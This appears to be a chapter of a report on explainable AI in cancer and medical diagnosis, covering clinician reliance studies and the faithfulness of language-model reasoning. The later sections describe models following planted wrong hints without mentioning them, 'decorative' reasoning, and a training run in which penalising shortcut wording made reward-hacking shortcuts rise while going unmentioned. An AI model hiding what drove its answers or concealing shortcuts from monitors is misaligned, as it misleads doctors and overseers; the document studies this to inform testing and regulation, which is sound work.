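The eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the model. With only a diagnosis from the model, their eyes stopped at an average of 19.6 points per case when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. When the model also gave reasons, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. This is encouraging for oversight, but in cases where the model was wrong, the team found no significant difference between the rounds with and without reasons.

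*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, reports a similar result with brain scans. Working alone, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

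### Why a convincing explanation can mislead

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, is partly a reasonable habit taken too far. If a model is usually right, a busy doctor who follows it will usually be right too, and checking every output takes time and seldom finds an error. The habit fails in the few cases where the model is wrong, which are the cases oversight is meant to catch.

Borra and colleagues warn that a lack of transparency may increase automation bias. An explanation can also increase this bias by giving the doctor something to agree with. Chanda and colleagues describe how this happened with older heat maps. If the map highlights the lower left of a lesion, a dermatologist looks there, finds a real sign of melanoma and assumes that the model used it, when the model may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark in the same area.

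A convincing explanation should raise a doctor's trust only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its explanations convince doctors in 90% of the cases where it is right and 85% of those where it is wrong. Doctors would then see convincing explanations for 72 right answers and 17 wrong ones, so a convincing explanation would raise the chance that the model is right from 80% to only 81%. If just 30% of the wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, the chance would rise to 92%. Developers who polish explanations until they always look sensible bring the two rates closer together, which removes the information doctors need to tell right answers from wrong ones.

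### Probabilities, similar cases and prototypes

The form of an AI's output can matter as much as whether it includes an explanation. In *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues compared three forms: a probability for each possible disease, a division of the diseases into two groups, and a set of similar images. The similar images are closest to an explanation because they let a doctor compare the lesion with known cases. In the part of the study that used mobile technology, doctors did better with the probabilities. An AI that the researchers had deliberately made faulty misled clinicians at every skill level, including experts.

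A much larger gain comes from a model designed to show its reasoning. Intensive-care units use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to detect seizures and similar patterns that can cause injury. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents a network that compares each recording with 45 prototypes, much as IAIA-BL does with masses on a mammogram. Its average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for a black box, so the design did not reduce accuracy.

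Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, sorted 100 recordings into six categories with the model's help and without it, two weeks apart. The display showed a probability for each category and a similar recording from among the prototypes. Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it, and all eight did better with it. Practice explains little of this difference, because the three who used the model first still averaged 20 points higher with it, compared with 27 points for the five who used it second.

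The study doesn't establish that the prototypes caused the improvement, because no one used the probabilities without them. One participant singled out the probabilities as useful, while another said the model struggled most with finding comparable recordings. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and a model trained on experts' labels probably does best on those. A third round with the probabilities alone would have separated the effect of the prototypes from that of good advice. Given the results on skin cancer, it is reasonable to expect that the probabilities account for much of the 24 points.

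### Measuring correct reliance

The outcome that matters is correct reliance, meaning that doctors follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need the doctor's diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the AI's diagnosis, the doctor's final diagnosis and a reliable reference such as a biopsy. They can then calculate two shares:

- Corrections accepted: among cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the doctor switched to the right answer.
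- Errors resisted: among cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the doctor kept the right answer.

Suppose a radiologist classifies 100 mammograms as cancer or no cancer and gets 70 right, while the AI gets 80 right. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10. The AI could therefore correct 20 of the radiologist's mistakes and mislead the radiologist in 10 other cases.

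| How the radiologist uses the AI | Corrections accepted | Errors resisted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 70% |
| Always follows it | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 80% |
| Often follows it | 15 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 80% |
| Follows it cautiously | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| Relies on it correctly | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 90% |

Three of these radiologists reach 80% accuracy, although one of them provides no oversight at all. Readers of a study that reports only accuracy could not tell them apart. Researchers should also report the figures separately for missed cancers and false alarms, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

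In the first melanoma study, participants agreed with about 80% of the model's correct diagnoses when they saw no reasons and 82% when they did. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by almost 5 points, from 63% to 68%. These are rough estimates that assume the model was right on about 81% of the lesions, as it was in testing. The reasons seem to have made participants more willing to agree in general, without helping them tell the model's correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. The 63% and 68% figures overstate how often the model misled people, because some participants would have made the same mistake alone.

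Good experiments also test how doctors respond to bad advice and bad explanations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* gave doctors both safe and unsafe recommendations for simulated patients with sepsis. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly shuffled the reasons attached to some of the advice. If doctors find shuffled reasons as persuasive as real ones, the content of the explanation isn't persuading them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compared AI recommendations with information from other doctors, which helps separate the influence of AI from that of any second opinion.

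Hospitals could also avoid some of the problem by not showing doctors the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the first melanoma study's data to examine a system in which the doctor and the AI judge each case independently and a program combines the two judgements. The AI then can't sway the doctor, but a radiologist who knew about a scar couldn't correct the AI and would need another way to get that information into the result.

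### Eighteen months in a Norwegian clinic

Experiments usually test an explanation that researchers have already designed. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed a team that had to find out what doctors wanted. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Over 18 months, three hospital specialists tried it on nine infants. They could see each prediction only after deciding on the child's further care.

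The developers expected to need explanation methods like SHAP and Grad-CAM. When they asked the clinicians what explanations would make them trust the model, the clinicians couldn't say. The developers then showed them only the prediction and waited for questions. For the second infant, the model predicted a 1% risk, but the clinicians had seen some slightly worrying signs. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

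The team had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying the same ten seconds of video until all three agreed, so it added a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second piece. For the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part, saw a clenched fist, and decided it was probably a coincidence because there were no other signs.

Like a heat map, the graph shows where the model found a higher risk but not why. The clinicians found it useful because it led them back to evidence they could judge for themselves, as the marks in the MASAI trial may have done for radiologists. Sporsem and colleagues conclude that developers should help doctors compare a prediction with their own assessment, and that describing how the model works internally may be unnecessary. This is good advice for tasks that doctors can already do by eye, but it would help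 much less with the test for DNA-repair defects, where pathologists have no established signs to look for.

The model and the clinicians clearly disagreed only about the eighth infant. The model put the risk at 76%, and the clinicians thought it was low. One of them wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and did another test of the child's movements, and the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to follow the child more closely. Oversight is supposed to work this way, with clinicians checking a warning against the evidence and making their own judgment. They could not yet be sure they were right, because clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only when a child is one or two years old.

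## Explanations written by language models

The clinicians in the Norwegian study wanted to know what the model had detected in a video, and the developers had to build a graph to help. A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, seems to make such explanations much easier to get. A radiologist can describe the 55-year-old woman's mass and get a recommendation with reasons. If the reasons don't mention the surgical scar, the radiologist can ask about it and get a reply in seconds. Many language models also write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer.

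An explanation written by a language model seems to meet every demand for one. It gives a doctor a stated basis for each recommendation, as FDA's test of independent review requires, and it gives a patient the plain language that the EU's Court of Justice requires. A company can also put it in a regulatory file at almost no extra cost. Researchers often accept such explanations too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on the written steps as an account of how the model worked.

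### Why the text is another output

When a language model writes "biopsy" and then "because the edge is spiculated", both the recommendation and the explanation come from calculations in many layers of a network, much as the 85% came from the mammography network. Because the model learned from text in which people give reasons, it can produce the reasons a radiologist would probably give, whether or not they affected its recommendation.

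Barez and colleagues describe a simple example in which researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model used some features that performed addition and others that worked like a lookup table, for sums such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. That explanation was plausible but left out the lookup table.

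A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer, and in a long calculation the model may need these steps. But the model can also answer directly from the original question without using them. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning, faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

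### Adding a hint

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning much as they test heat maps, by planting a cue whose effect they can measure. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint affected its choice, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

In an early experiment from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions in which the order of the options suggested an answer. For example, the correct option in the worked examples was always B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the suggested answer. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

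Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line that named a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
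| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

The models' failure to mention the hint matters more than their following it, which is unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions. Suppose a referral letter says that the woman's mass is "probably just scar tissue", and a language model recommends a repeat mammogram in six months. If that phrase determined the recommendation but the explanation discusses only the shape and density of the mass, the radiologist may mistake a repetition of the letter for a second opinion.

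Claude followed the wrong hint as often as the other models, but its explanations would at least have warned a careful reader about half the time. The team counted mentions with an automatic text search, which may have missed subtle ones. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, so the rates may have changed. The cue from 2023 had already lost its effect. When the correct answer in the worked examples was always B, the three models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases.

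General tests give similar results. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. An explanation that omits the planted answer may still describe the other steps correctly.

Clear failures are rarer without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does very well on this test but very badly on the hint test because they measure different faults, and a model can avoid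 contradicting itself while leaving out the cue that decided its answer. The hint test is probably more relevant to hospitals, because medical records are full of other people's opinions.

### Changing a medical detail

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed the facts of medical questions instead of adding hints. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the team changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and the model gave the same answer.

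One study tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and could compare the reasoning for 11 of them. When the researchers changed a patient's age or sex, the severity of a condition or the presence of a symptom, in 72.9% of the results the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

Two doctors checked 197 altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them. But a doctor reading the reasoning would expect it to take account of the patient's actual symptoms. A model might have used the new detail without writing it down, so the team also ran two other tests. Deleting, reordering or altering steps in the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged in most models. The nine models that the team also asked to answer without reasoning typically did about as well.

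Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't determine the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful if it helps a doctor notice a mistake. Most of the models they tested were small, and multiple-choice questions may need less reasoning than a real patient's case, so the 72.9% figure should not be applied to the best current models.

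Afolabi and colleagues studied the same issue by asking each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a short quotation from the question, then hiding the quoted passages one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models didn't use the quoted passages, because medical signs often overlap. One question described a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. Hiding the silver hair leaves enough evidence for the same diagnosis, so the answer could stay the same even if the model used every sign. Similarly, the earlier model needed only one of two features, so removing one when both were present would not change its answer.

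The team also reports that hiding passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and takes this as a sign that the reasoning was not causal. But the rates have different denominators. ChatGPT got only eight questions wrong, so correcting three would be a rate of 38%, while spoiling five of its 92 right answers would be about 5%. Overall, accuracy fell by one to five percentage points when passages were hidden, so the models did make some use of them.

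A hospital still needs these tests even if it chooses the most accurate model. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) deleted text from clinical cases to see whether models' answers changed. It concludes that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are all misleading signs of faithfulness.

### What happens when training rewards good-looking reasoning

Written reasoning can also become less faithful during training. In October 2026, Google published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In it, Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) applied to the model's written reasoning.

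Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results of training a model with a penalty. Wording about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

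A regulator could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If it approved medical models partly on how sound their written reasons looked to a panel of doctors, developers would have a commercial incentive to train for that approval. A sentence like "the referral letter suggests scar tissue, so a repeat mammogram is enough" would lower a model's rating, and training could remove the sentence without changing the model's dependence on the letter. The reasoning would then look better to the panel, which would no longer have the evidence it needed to find the fault.

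The regulator should instead ask for tests that change the input, with results for each medical task. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also recommends testing faithfulness through interventions, not scoring it from the text alone. The regulator could also require developers to disclose whether they rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning during training. Google's result comes from one small run outside medicine, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a cancer product, but it is still a good reason not to make attractive reasoning a condition of approval.

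### Citing guidelines and studies

One remedy is to have the model support its statements with sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites them. Mesinovic and colleagues suggest using medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and published studies as the source documents.

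If the model recommends a biopsy for the 55-year-old woman and cites the 2% rule, the radiologist can confirm the rule in the guideline. But the guideline doesn't show why the model put her risk above 2%, or whether it took account of the scar.

The sources could still play a larger part than they did in Watson for Oncology, which attached studies to advice it had already produced. With retrieval, the model receives the passages before it answers, so they can influence its recommendation. But the model might make the same recommendation from its training alone and use the passage only as a citation. A developer can test this by altering the retrieved rule, for example by changing a threshold to 20%, and checking whether the recommendation for a borderline patient changes. The developer should run this test outside the clinic, because a model that follows the altered rule will give dangerous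 advice.

Mesinovic and colleagues propose measuring faithfulness by checking whether a model's explanation for choosing a blood pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. This usefully tests whether the explanation is medically correct, but a model could choose a drug for a bad reason and then write a justification that matches the guidelines. Mesinovic and colleagues also warn that models with retrieval may find the wrong documents and still invent facts.

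How the model reached its answer hardly matters if an oncologist can check both the tumour's receptor status and the guideline, as in the earlier decision-support example. Retrieval works well for such decisions, but it helps much less when the advice rests on a judgement about an image, because no guideline describes what the network found in a particular woman's mammogram.

### Putting another model's scores into words

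Developers can also keep a conventional prediction model and use a language model only to put explanations of its predictions into words. For example, the language model might turn SHAP shares of 40 points for the edge of the mass and 20 for the woman's age into a short paragraph. Many doctors would find this easier to read than a chart.

The narrator also adds a second source of error. SHAP or LIME may misdescribe the prediction model, and the narrator may misdescribe the scores. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the whole explanation would be right about 81% of the time. For example, a narrator might write that the spiky edge raised the risk "because it shows the tumour invading nearby tissue". A radiologist might give that reason, but nothing in the scores supports it. The narrator might also leave out the reference group, without which the shares have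 no clear meaning.

Errors in narration are easier to find than errors in the original explanation, because the scores the text should report are known. Software can check whether each number and its direction match the table, and the display can show the table next to the text. Neither measure makes the scores themselves more faithful.

*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diabetes. A random forest makes the prediction, LIME scores the inputs, and a language model with access to a medical reference collection puts the scores into words. The language model also makes its own prediction from the patient's data and explains it. As a safeguard, the system shows this second explanation only when the two predictions agree.

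The random forest was right for 75% of test patients and the language model for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. There are only two possible answers, so both were right for about 64% of patients and both wrong for about 18%. The safeguard would therefore let through about 18 of every 25 mistakes by the random forest, each with a supporting explanation. It would also withhold the explanation for about 11% of all patients even though the random forest had classified them correctly.

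Even when both predictions are right, the explanation that passes the safeguard describes the language model's own prediction, which it made without seeing the LIME scores. The two models can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons. The random forest may have relied on blood sugar and the language model on body weight, so a doctor could receive one model's prediction with another model's explanation. Mannocci and colleagues present their safeguard as a minimal version. A better one would show the narrated LIME scores and label the language model's view as a separate opinion.

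### General and narrow models

A hospital may have to choose between a general language model and a narrow model built for one cancer task, such as classifying masses on mammograms. The two differ in what they offer a doctor and an auditor (anyone who checks the system across many patients).

| | General language model | Narrow cancer model |
|---|---|---|
| For the doctor | Written reasons, sources and replies to follow-up questions | A score, with a heat map, named features or similar images, depending on the design |
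| For the auditor | Answers to altered cases, over an almost unlimited range of tasks | Error rates on one defined task, and sometimes parts that a person can inspect |

The general model is better at using information given in words. The radiologist can tell it about the surgery six years ago, whereas a narrow model that takes only an image cannot accept that information. But if the general model replies, "I have allowed for the scar", that reply is also generated text and may not be accurate. The radiologist could test it by submitting the same case with and without the surgical history and comparing the recommendations.

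One comparison isn't enough, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, as Mesinovic and colleagues point out. Suppose it recommends a biopsy in nine of ten runs when the input leaves out the surgery and in six of ten when the input includes it. That difference could easily be due to chance, while 90 and 60 out of 100 would be convincing. The auditor should do these runs, since radiologists don't have time to run a case 200 times.

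With IAIA-BL, the prototype model for mammograms, the radiologist can correct the score for the scar. An auditor can inspect every prototype and would get the same score for the same image every time. A narrow black box offers the radiologist far less, but an auditor can still measure its sensitivity on one kind of patient and one kind of scanner, or test it in a trial like MASAI. A general model might receive questions about mammograms, chemotherapy and drug interactions, and good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on the others.

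Training a general model on medical text doesn't give it these advantages. In Xu and colleagues' tests, medically trained models were right 44% of the time on average, compared with 58% for general ones. The team also measured whether answers responded more to important changes in a case than to trivial ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Both kinds of model averaged 0.52. Language models can still help build a narrow tool, for example by drafting its rules.

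Companies often release new versions of general models, which makes auditing harder, and Mesinovic and colleagues expect regulators to struggle to keep up. A hospital could require a fixed version in its contract and repeat the hint and detail tests before accepting a new one. It would also need to keep the exact input, retrieved passages and output for each patient, since running the case again might not reproduce the advice.

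Auditors can also find more problems if they have more access to the model. They can catch some contradictions just by reading the text, such as a tumour that measures 16 mm in one step and 13 mm in the next. To find an unmentioned hint, they have to run the model on altered cases. A hospital that uses a general model over the internet can do both, but it usually can't examine the network's internal calculations, so it would probably miss a medical equivalent of the shortcut for 36 + 59.
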